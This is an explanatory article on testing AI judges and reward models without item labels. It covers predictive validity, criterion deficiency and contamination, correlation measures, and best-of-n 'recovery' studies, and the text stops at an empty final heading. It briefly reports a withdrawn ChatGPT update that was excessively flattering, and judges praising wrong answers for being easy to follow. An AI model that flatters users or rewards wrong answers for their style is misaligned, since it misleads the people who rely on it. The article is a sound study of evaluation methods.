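# Validating AI judges by the outcomes they predict, without labels on individual items

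## How a judge can be tested without labels on its verdicts

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. A developer comparing two chatbots can pay people to read thousands of replies, or can have a third model judge them using instructions on what makes an answer good. The use of AI judges spread after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another.

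That check needed human votes on the same answers GPT-4 had judged. No such votes exist for much of the work that judges now score, so a developer needs another way to test whether the scores are informative. One option is to use the scores and later check whether the items that scored well turned out well.

### Scores, verdicts and their uses

A pointwise judge reads one output and returns a number, say 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. A pairwise judge reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging scales poorly, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and that pointwise scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. An item is whatever the judge gives one verdict on, either a single output or a pair.

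Many judges are general-purpose language models that work from a written prompt. A reward model is a judge that developers train to give a numerical score, usually from a large collection of human choices between pairs of outputs. A common training method fits the scores $r$ so that

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores then mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means people should prefer A about 88% of the time. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang et al., 2024) lists reward models among the roles a judge can fill, along with graders, critics and verifiers. The question of whether the scores can be trusted is much the same for each kind of judge.

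Developers mainly use a judge's scores in two ways. They rank systems, which are competing models or configurations, by averaging each system's scores over many prompts. Or they keep the highest-scoring outputs of a single model, the policy, or train it to produce more like them. Selection and training require finer distinctions than ranking does. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a set of answers for each use. In the easy set, six models of very different strength answered every question, and in the hard set, one model answered every question six times. Judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the hard set.

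### Why item labels may be missing

An item label is a trusted answer to whether a judge's verdict on one item is right. With enough item labels, testing a judge only requires counting how many of its verdicts are right.

Labeling takes time. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level researchers compare pairs of answers from their two question sets. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set. The hard set has 650 questions with 15 pairs each, so one person would need about 1,700 hours to label every pair once.

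A larger budget doesn't always make labels available. Only a few dozen people may be able to check a proof in a narrow branch of mathematics, and their time is limited. When a judge scores a proposal for an experiment, nobody can label the verdict until someone runs the experiment.

Raters may also disagree for good reasons. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the cultural setting, and a rater who must answer yes or no may find both answers defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue that many such items have no single correct label, and that forcing one onto them can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. When they tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the one they picked using the usual agreement check performed 34% worse, by their measure, than the one they picked after allowing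 for items with several reasonable answers.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, provides an extreme example of noisy human labels. Its three human annotators agreed on comprehensiveness at only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three AI judges agreed with each other at 0.41, but each correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the annotators' average. The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgment. That may be true, but noisy labels could produce much the same result. When three raters agree at only 0.09, their average is so noisy that even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

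### A judge that repeats itself and is wrong

Without labels, a developer can still check whether a judge agrees with itself. This tests reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, whether or not that result is right. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) pass on a shorthand for distinguishing reliability ("can it be repeated?") from validity ("is it right?").

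A judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still be biased towards one position on the page. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 16 judges with repeated runs. One of them, the small model Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 for consistency between runs, where 1 is perfect repetition. But about 69% of its wins went to the same position, whichever answer was there. The experimenters presented every pair in both orders, so without position bias the figure would have been 50%.

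Stricter consistency checks would catch that fault. Feng and colleagues swap the order of the answers and also look for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Across thirteen models, their results correlated with performance on labelled benchmarks at roughly 0.8 to 0.9, so consistency is some evidence of competence. It isn't proof, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass both checks.

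*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by editing scientific claims. The seven judges it tested kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference. When human annotators found that an edit had changed whether a claim overreached its evidence, the judges changed their verdict only 31.9% of the time. A judge can easily be stable if it barely responds to what it is supposed to measure. A developer needs evidence from outside the judge to learn whether its scores are right.

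### From the score to an outcome and back

Psychologists worked out the logic of such evidence for tests of people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl describe the usual procedure, in which an investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of what the test should predict (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two. If the criterion is measured some time after the test, the study concerns predictive validity. In their example, an employer with no interest in blocks gives applicants a test with blocks because the score may predict something about the worker that matters to the employer.

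An AI judge's predictive validity is the degree to which its scores predict an outcome observed later. Jacobs and Wallach use the term more broadly and also count properties that come before the thing measured. The order in time is important for judges because developers use the scores to make decisions before anyone knows the outcome.

Most validation of judges has taken another route. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, found that early studies mainly correlated judges' scores with human ratings of the same outputs. The typical workflow that Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, describe still ends with a correlation against some reference metric. A test by outcomes replaces the reference ratings with a chain of four steps:

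1. The judge scores items.
2. Someone averages the scores or acts on them.
3. Later, someone observes an outcome.
4. The investigator reads the outcome back as evidence about the judge.

A company might have five candidate models for customer support. A judge scores each model's replies to the same thousand requests, and the company averages each model's scores. It then gives each model to a different fifth of its customers for a month and records how many of their tasks get done. If the models with higher averages also complete more tasks, the company has some reason to trust the judge's next ranking, even though nobody labeled any individual replies.

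The company could also have acted on the scores, for instance by training a model on them. The scores would then have partly caused the outcome, which is a different kind of evidence from a correlation between the two. Either way, the inference in step 4 is the weak point, because the outcome may leave out much of what makes a reply good, or favour the same irrelevant features as the judge. The judge could also put the five averages in the correct order and still be wrong about many individual replies.

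Three kinds of outcome can close the chain:

- **The quality of policies:** developers select or train on the judge's scores, then measure how good the resulting outputs are by some independent standard.
- **User behaviour in deployment:** people use the systems, and the developer records what they do, such as finishing a task, coming back or giving up.
- **Slower expert ranking:** specialists compare the same systems with more time, better tools or more information than the judge had.

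Tests that train a policy usually use one of a few standard methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, developers train a reward model on those choices, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model. A penalty normally keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for that last step. It samples outputs from the policy, makes the ones that score better than expected more likely and the rest less likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update.

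Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of outputs, each with a winner and a loser, without a separate reward model. It raises the policy's probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. If a judge picks the winners, its verdicts shape the policy too.

### Putting a number on the agreement

Suppose the support company ends up with these invented figures.

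| System | Judge's average score | Tasks completed | Judge's rank | Outcome rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 70% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 8.0 | 74% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 7.8 | 62% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7.6 | 66% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 3.4 | 28% | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if the company plotted scores against completed tasks. Write $u_i$ for how far system $i$'s score lies above the average score, and $v_i$ for how far its outcome lies above the average outcome, with a minus sign for anything below average. The formula is then

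$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}$$

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. It doesn't depend on the units, so one variable can be a score out of 10 and the other a percentage. Here it is 0.98.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks instead of the raw figures. Without ties, it simplifies to $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2 - 1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems. Here, the two ranks differ by one place for four systems and match for E, so the correlation is 0.80.

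Kendall correlation is computed from pairs of systems. Five systems make ten pairs. The judge has eight of them in the right order and two reversed (A with B, and C with D), so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.60. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 80%. Without ties, the two measures carry the same information, since Kendall's coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one. But a judge that guessed would average 50% on pairwise accuracy and 0 on Kendall, so 80% looks more impressive than 0.60 even though both describe the same result.

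System E does a lot of the work in these figures. It is far worse than the others and any sensible judge would notice. Leaving it out changes the picture:

| Measure | All five systems | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 80% | 67% |

Pearson falls furthest because it increases with the size of the gap between E and the rest. This matters for fixed pass marks. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) requires a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and human consensus scores before the judge goes on to a second test. That correlation is across answers rather than systems, but a few very bad answers can raise it in the same way.

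The four measures also don't account for how the company planned to use the ranking. The judge correctly identified the weakest model to drop, but if the company had wanted to release only the best model, it would have picked A, whose task completion rate was four percentage points below the best model's.

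## What an outcome measures and what it leaves out

The support company in the example tested its judge against completed tasks. That choice needs a defence, because a customer can complete a task and still leave with wrong information, or give up because the payment page crashed. Employers had the same difficulty when they began testing job applicants. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) explains that validating a test is conceptually simple once an employer has an adequate measure of job performance. The difficulty, known as the criterion problem, is that performance has no single true measure against which to check the one an employer chooses.

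### From convenient measures to doubts about them

Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, describes how researchers early in the twentieth century looked for tests that would predict problems such as accidents and turnover. These seemed the obvious criteria because employers had too much of both. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, pointed out that some toolmakers moved from factory to factory to broaden their skills and took pride in not staying long with one firm. An employer who measured success by length of service could therefore have underrated some very good toolmakers.

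By mid-century psychologists had run hundreds of validation studies, and it was becoming clear that they had taken far more care over the tests than over the criteria, the measures the tests were meant to predict. Jenkins complained in 1946 that his fellow psychologists treated criteria as "either given of God or just to be found lying about" (quoted in Dailey, 1990, *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development*). Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, trace the problem from 1917 to 1992 and observe that most, if not all, of the field's pioneers addressed it. They describe psychologists gradually moving from predicting whatever measure was available to asking whether the measure itself was valid. Kell (2022), in *The criterion problem in cross-cultural performance research*, still calls the problem a serious challenge after more than a century.

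In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike sorted criteria by how close they come to what an employer finally wants. An immediate criterion is available soon, such as whether a trainee pilot passes primary flying school. An intermediate criterion comes later and is closer to the job, such as gunnery scores in advanced training or a commander's rating. The ultimate criterion, in Dailey's summary, includes everything that ultimately defines success on the job. For a wartime pilot that meant performance in combat, but the psychologists who selected American aircrew could rarely get usable records of it, so they mostly had to validate their tests against training results.

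A test validated against an early criterion may predict only the part of that criterion that doesn't matter. A vocabulary test could predict grades in gunnery school quite well and be useless for choosing gunners who hit their targets in combat. Similarly, a judge's scores for AI tutors might predict which tutor students rate highest after a lesson, and perhaps even the students' exam results that term, without predicting what the students understand two years later.

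### Deficiency and contamination

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validation but had put little effort into constructing criteria. They then classified the ways a criterion can go wrong. A teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), lists their four types:

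- Deficiency: the criterion omits something that matters.
- Contamination: the criterion includes something that doesn't belong.
- Scale unit bias: equal steps on the scale don't stand for equal differences in performance.
- Distortion: someone combines the elements of the criterion with the wrong weights.

Whether criteria are deficient depends on their purpose, as Dailey's study of bank tellers shows. Dailey gave 157 tellers a 20-minute paper test of making change. The criteria, collected over three months, were the amounts by which their cash ran over and short, the number of such errors, customers' complaints about change, and a supervisor's rating of how well each teller made change. These criteria are sensible for a test of making change, but they would be deficient as a measure of a good teller, since a teller could do well on all five and still be rude to customers. The textbook chapter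 *Evaluating Criterion* adds that deficiency also covers anything the researchers didn't think to include, which makes it hard to rule out.

Sales volume is a standard example of contamination, because it depends partly on conditions outside the seller's control. A mediocre salesperson with a rich district may outsell a good one with a poor district. In a more troubling case from the Society's note, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The score has influenced the rating, which is the criterion, so the two will agree even if the test predicts nothing. The same problem arises when experts see an AI judge's scores before they rank the systems.

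### What a correction for noise can repair

Outcomes are also noisy. If the support company repeated its trial with different customers, the completion rates would come out slightly different. Write the observed outcome as $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the part that would repeat and $e$ is random error unrelated to $t$ or to the judge's score $x$. The outcome's reliability $\rho$ is the share of its variance that comes from $t$. Noise widens the spread of $y$ without changing how $x$ and $y$ vary together, so it lowers the correlation:

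$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{cov}(x,t)}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y} = r_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_y} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho}$$

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Psychologists call the effect attenuation. If a judge has a true validity of 0.6 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.5, the developer will observe a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.42, and can divide 0.42 by 0.71 to get back to 0.6. A validity of 0.6 would be respectable for a judge, since Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the average validity of an ability test combined with a structured job interview at 0.63.

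To use the correction, the company needs an estimate of reliability. It could split each model's customers at random into two halves and correlate the halves' completion rates across models. If that correlation were one third, the usual formula for doubling the sample, $2r/(1+r)$, would give a reliability of 0.5 for the full groups. But both halves used the models in the same month. If a holiday rush suited one model, that model's advantage would appear in both halves and be counted as reliable. Gottfredson notes more generally that the investigator has to choose which sources of variation to treat as error.

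Gottfredson notes that, with enough data, a noisy criterion selects the same predictors as a cleaner measure of the same performance. By the formula, two judges with true validities of 0.6 and 0.5 would have correlations of 0.42 and 0.35 with the outcome above, so the better judge would still rank higher. Correlations also fall when the systems are similar in quality, but that is a separate problem from noise.

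Contamination can put the judges in the wrong order, and correcting for reliability won't fix this. Reliability only measures how well the outcome repeats, and a contaminant can repeat perfectly. Suppose half the variance in crowd votes is noise, and the repeatable half comes equally from the quality of the answers and from attractive formatting, which are unrelated. One judge's scores correlate at 0.85 with quality and not at all with formatting, and another's do the reverse. Both judges' scores will correlate with the votes at 0.42, and the correction will raise both correlations to 0.6, even though the second judge is worthless for measuring quality.

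The correction also doesn't fix deficiency, because the missing part of the goal was never measured. Suppose the company cares equally about completed tasks and accurate information, which vary independently across its models, but records only completion. If a judge's corrected correlation with completion is 0.6, its correlation with the company's real goal could be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.99, depending on how its scores relate to accuracy. The company would have to measure accuracy to narrow that range.

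### Five outcomes for AI judges

The same questions apply to the outcomes that developers are most likely to use. The delays in this table are rough and depend on how much data the developer needs.

| Outcome | What it omits | What contaminates it | How late it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd votes | Errors the voter can't spot; anything that happens after the vote | Length, formatting, flattery, who chooses to vote | Seconds for a vote, days or weeks for a ranking |
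| Retention | Whether the help was any good; users who got what they needed and left | Habit, price, marketing, lack of alternatives | Weeks to months |
| Task completion | How well the user did the task; costs that appear later | Difficulty of the tasks, skill of the users, faults elsewhere in the product | Minutes to days for a task, weeks for a stable rate |
| Benchmark score after training | Every ability the benchmark doesn't cover | Test questions in the training data; training settings unrelated to the judge | Hours to weeks |
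| Expert ranking | How ordinary users fare; whatever the experts had no time to check | House style, loyalty to a school of thought, guesses about which system wrote what | Days to months |

An outcome observed later isn't necessarily a better measure. Retention usually takes longer to observe than task completion, but a price cut can raise retention without any change in the model. The toolmaker problem also affects retention, since a user who learns to do the work alone may stop coming back.

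A single figure can also combine failures that have different causes. Bingham and Freyd describe an attempt to choose taxi drivers using tests meant to predict accidents. The accidents had different causes, including recklessness, carelessness about the car's condition and emotional instability. An uncompleted task could mean that the model gave a wrong answer, that it refused to answer or that the user left for an unrelated reason. Even if a judge detects wrong answers very well, its scores may correlate only weakly with a completion rate that mixes all three.

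Outcome measures can also get worse with use, a problem Gottfredson calls susceptibility to compromise. Supervisors may rate honestly for a research project, then rate differently once pay depends on the result. Gottfredson cites a finding that scores on the same performance measure were sometimes uncorrelated when collected once for research and again for appraisal. Crowd votes face similar pressure once developers compete for them. User approval can mislead even without competition. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well with users in early tests but proved excessively flattering.

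### One composite or several outcomes

With several imperfect outcomes available, a developer can combine them into one score or test the judge against each. Psychologists argued for decades about which to do. Dailey traces the case for a composite to Toops, who insisted in 1944 that test work needs one general success score for each person. An employer has to hire or reject, so somebody will combine the criteria anyway, and a stated formula is easier to inspect than a manager's private weighting. Brogden and Taylor wanted to express all the criteria in money, which would settle the weights, but many kinds of success have no obvious price.

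Opponents replied that a sum of unrelated things has no clear meaning. Cattell's 1957 example was that ten men and two bottles of beer don't make the same total as two men and ten bottles. Ghiselli argued that even simple jobs have no general factor, meaning no common element shared by all aspects of performance.

Later evidence is more favourable to the composite. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, report that the different dimensions of performance correlate positively, which suggests that a general factor exists. One possible cause was halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression of a worker to influence every rating. They conclude that individual raters' halo alone can't explain the factor, though researchers still disagree about what the factor is.

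A composite outcome loses little information about a judge when the outcomes agree across systems, for example when models with higher completion rates also keep more users and please the experts. If the outcomes are unrelated, the composite can hide a serious gap in what the judge predicts. Suppose one judge correlates at 0.7 with completion and at 0 with accuracy, and a second correlates at 0.35 with each. The table shows how the judges compare against a composite of completion and accuracy, assuming that the two outcomes are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

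| Weights in the composite | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Completion counts double | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy counts double | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The weights determine which judge looks better, and with equal weights the result would not show the company that the first judge's scores carry no information about accuracy. The right weights also depend on the decision. *The Criterion Domain*, a textbook chapter, compares the weights an employer might use for promoting people with those it might use for dismissing them. Similarly, a company might weight accuracy more heavily when choosing which model to release than when deciding which prototype to drop.

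Dailey says a developer should avoid choosing the weights that maximise the outcome's correlation with the predictor. Nagle, an earlier critic, called this method backwards. A developer who used it to validate a judge would be adjusting the outcome until the judge looked good.

Bingham and Freyd advised correlating a test with each criterion separately, because it may predict one sort of accomplishment and not another. They also remarked that using several loosely related criteria raises the probability of finding a high correlation, and they seem to have meant this as a recommendation. But with five models and six outcomes, a high correlation somewhere could easily be luck. Inn, Hulin and Tucker (1972), in *Three Sources of Criterion Variance*, object that using several criteria only multiplies the original problem, because each criterion needs its own justification.

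Schmidt and Kaplan proposed in 1971 that investigators combine the outcomes into a weighted composite and also report the correlation with each outcome separately. This approach carries over well to AI judges. The developer fixes the weights before seeing the results and uses the composite to decide whether to adopt the judge. The separate correlations then show which outcomes the judge's scores fail to predict.

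### Whether the test is circular

A sceptic can object that this kind of validation never ends. If the outcome is imperfect, it needs validating too, and that takes another outcome, which will also be imperfect.

Cronbach and Meehl accept much of the objection. They imagine a psychologist who tests whether a count of dots in a patient's drawing reveals compulsive rigidity, using a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The dot count may be at least as good a sign of rigidity as the straightened blotter. If the test and the criterion correlate, the psychologist should conclude that they share some common factor, without assuming that the criterion is the better measure.

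Their solution is construct validity. A construct is an attribute that nobody observes directly, such as anxiety in a person or helpfulness in an AI system. To show that a test measures a construct, the investigator sets out what the construct should and shouldn't be related to, then checks as many of those predictions as possible, without having to treat any one measure as the true one. In their invented example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair thinking and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the rival theory that it measures academic ambition.

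A developer who believes a judge measures the correctness of code could predict that its scores will fall when someone inserts a bug, that programs with higher scores will need fewer repairs over the next six months, and that adding cheerful comments will not change the scores. Each check is fallible in a different way, so a judge that measured something else would have trouble passing all three. The argument is weaker if the checks share a flaw. For example, if a judge could pass three checks just by favoring confident prose, passing all of them would be little more evidence than passing one.

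Correlations with irrelevant features can also limit validity. Cronbach and Meehl consider a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. Likewise, if a judge's scores correlate at 0.40 with the length of the answers, and length is irrelevant to quality in that set of answers, at least 16% of the reliable variance in the scores has nothing to do with quality.

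A measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion that first justified it. People adopted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Different observers then got the same reading from it, and it made physical regularities, such as melting points, much easier to see. Eventually a theory explained why it worked, and touch stopped being the standard. Cronbach and Meehl call this the bootstraps effect.

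An AI judge could, in the same way, come to be trusted over the standard it was first checked against. Suppose a developer first trusted a code judge because it usually agreed with programmers' votes. If the programs it rated higher kept proving more reliable in the cases where it and the voters disagreed, the developer would have grounds to trust the judge over the votes. A single failure to find a predicted correlation is harder to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the fault may lie in either measure or in the investigator's idea of what they have in common. Repeated failures do count against the claim that the test measures the construct.

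## Selecting the best of several answers as an inexpensive test

It can take months to learn which programs need repairs. A developer can get evidence about a judge within hours by letting it choose among several answers and measuring how good its choices are. The procedure is called best-of-n sampling:

1. The policy writes n answers to each of many prompts.
2. The judge scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
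3. The developer rates the kept answers on a measure the judge had no access to, such as a set of hidden tests for a program.
4. The developer compares the result with what random selection and perfect selection would have achieved.

Suppose a policy writes four programs for each of 500 tasks. A program chosen at random passes the hidden tests 40% of the time, and for 70% of the tasks at least one of the four programs passes. If the judge's picks pass 49% of the time, the judge has gained 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30%. This share is its recovery:

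$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's picks} - \text{random picks}}{\text{best picks} - \text{random picks}}$$

Each term is an average quality over all prompts. A recovery of zero means the judge does no better than chance, and a negative one means it tends to pick worse answers.

The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training a model. The developer can also reuse the same answers and quality ratings to test any number of judges.

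### How much a judge's choices should gain

A simple model shows what determines the gain. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Among those answers, the judge's scores are also normal and correlate with quality at $\rho$, the within-prompt correlation. If $s$ is a score and $q$ a quality, both measured in standard deviations from the prompt's average, then

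$$q = \rho s + \text{noise}$$

where the noise averages zero and is unrelated to $s$. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average is therefore, on average, $\rho$ standard deviations better than average. The judge picks the highest of n scores. Write $m_n$ for the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected gain over random selection is

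$$\text{gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_n$$

The value of $m_n$ is 0.56 for two answers, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and $\rho$ is 0.3, using the judge to select the best answer should raise quality by about 3 points with four answers and 5 with sixteen.

A perfect judge has a $\rho$ of 1 and gains $\sigma \times m_n$. Dividing a judge's gain by the perfect judge's gain leaves $\rho$, so in this model recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, whatever the number of answers. This result assumes that scores never tie.

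### A respectable correlation with a low recovery

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) ran the test on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge, identified in the paper as GPT-5, rated every answer from 0 to 100.

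The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, which many teams would consider high enough to accept a judge, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

This is because differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and a judge that scores those answers lower will agree with the reference even if it can't help choose between answers to the same prompt. When each answer was scored relative to the average for its prompt, the judge's scores and the reference scores correlated at only 0.27.

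These figures are enough to work out how much each part contributed to the overall correlation:

$$0.47 \approx \underbrace{0.53 \times \sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}}_{\text{between prompts: } 0.41} + \underbrace{0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}}_{\text{within prompts: } 0.06}$$

The 0.53 correlation between prompt averages follows from the other numbers. With the same variances, a judge that couldn't distinguish between answers to the same prompt could still have reached 0.41.

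With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the normal model predicts a recovery of 27%, six percentage points more than the judge achieved. Landesberg attributes the gap partly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Besides lowering the correlation itself, ties limit how far the top score can stand out. A judge that gave only two scores, each half the time, would gain about 15% less from choosing among four answers than the normal model predicts from its correlation. Landesberg also mentions that quality may not be normally distributed and that the judge's noise may vary with quality.

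Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery stays within six points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so the simple model works fairly well. Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't improve recovery, because the highest score stays the highest. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores this way, the overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

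Landesberg used a quality score stored with each answer as the reference, but doesn't say who or what produced it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) had used a matching set of Arena prompts and models, with reference scores from GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The later study probably reused those scores. If so, the 21% measures how well a judge reproduces GPT-5's scores rather than how well it picks answers that people prefer. But it would then be odd for GPT-5 to agree with its own scores at only 0.47 when GPT-5.2 reached 0.87.

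A smaller trial avoided the problem by using the correctness of math answers as its reference. On 512 problems with 32 answers each, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%.

### Whether comparing answers directly helps

If ties are part of the problem, asking the judge which of two answers is better might recover information missing from its scores. When Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the judge's scores tied but the reference scores did not, the direct comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time. The recovery figures are somewhat higher because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

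Comparisons had no such advantage when the judge chose among four answers. When GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair of answers to each of 100 prompts, its recovery was 12.3%, against 26.2% when it scored answers separately. GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons on 40 prompts, at 68.6% against 79.8%. Both judges used more than twice as many tokens for comparisons as for separate scores. These samples are small, but the results are reason enough to test a judge with the format and number of answers that will be used in practice.

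### Selection across many judges and tasks

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n to check a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of the prompts, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. To see whether accuracy on these labeled items predicts anything useful, they had one open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other evaluations covering math, code, factual questions, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked from the same answers.

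Reward models that did better on the benchmark also made better picks, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two averages. A developer with no item labels could therefore use the quality of the picks as a rough substitute for a labeled benchmark when comparing reward models. However, the study covered a wide range of reward models, which probably raised the correlation, and a single policy wrote all the answers. The correlation was also weaker for some tasks, including factual questions and instruction following.

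Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, used the JETTS benchmark to test judges that explain or compare in words. They paired ten judges with up to eight policies on math, code and instruction following. In the selection task, the judge chose from ten answers: nine random samples and the policy's default answer, produced by always taking the most likely next token.

They measured gains over the default answer, which is a harder baseline than a random pick because it is usually better. On their scale, where 0 is the default answer and 1 is perfect selection, random picking scored −0.19. The best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 0.18, a recovery of roughly 31% of the gap between random picking and perfect selection. Four of the ten judges beat random picking but scored below zero, so a developer would have done better to take the default answer than to use them.

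The judges helped most with instruction following and usually made results worse on code. In math, none reliably beat a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer among the samples. Ties were again a problem when judges rated answers one at a time. Some judges gave all ten answers the same high rating.

Selection also separated judges that had scored similarly on labeled pairs. The 8B and 70B versions of Skywork-Critic differ by about 4 points of accuracy on the original RewardBench, but they scored 0.04 and 0.18 on JETTS. Zhou and colleagues suggest that pairs in the older benchmark come from different models, so a judge can identify the better answer by its style. In JETTS, all ten answers come from one model.

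JETTS also tested two other uses of a judge:

- **Guiding a search:** the policy writes a solution step by step, and at each step the judge keeps five of ten partial solutions. The best judge scored 0.14. A 7B reward model trained to score individual steps scored 0.20.
- **Guiding revisions:** the judge criticises an answer and the policy revises it, up to nine times. With no judge did this beat both the default answer and simple selection from ten samples.

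Judges that selected well also tended to guide searches well, so the selection test is a reasonable, less expensive substitute for the search test. It is much less useful for assessing a judge's written criticism. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions and found judges praising wrong answers for being easy to follow and demanding stylistic changes to correct ones.

### When there is little to select

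The gain formula includes the spread of quality, $\sigma$, so selecting with even an excellent judge gains almost nothing when the answers are nearly equal in quality. Recovery is then the ratio of two small numbers and is hard to estimate. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all four answers from the same model with the same instructions. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, though with so few prompts the recovery estimate could easily be far off.

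Adding an obviously bad answer raises recovery. When Landesberg included the deliberately unhelpful answers that the main test had left out, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% with the same judge. Recovery therefore depends on the set of answers as well as the judge. If a company plans to choose between samples from one model, it should test the judge on samples from that model.

The test also needs a trusted measure of quality, which exists for many programs and math problems but not for much of the other work that judges score. To compare two judges, a developer only has to rate their picks on the questions where they chose different answers, because random and perfect selection give the same results for both. Calculating recovery takes more work, because the developer has to rate all n answers to find the best one. Those ratings are close to item labels, and the selection test then adds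 a way to weight the judge's mistakes by how much quality they lose.

Noise in the ratings lowers recovery, just as noise in an outcome lowers a correlation.

### Why more samples can stop helping

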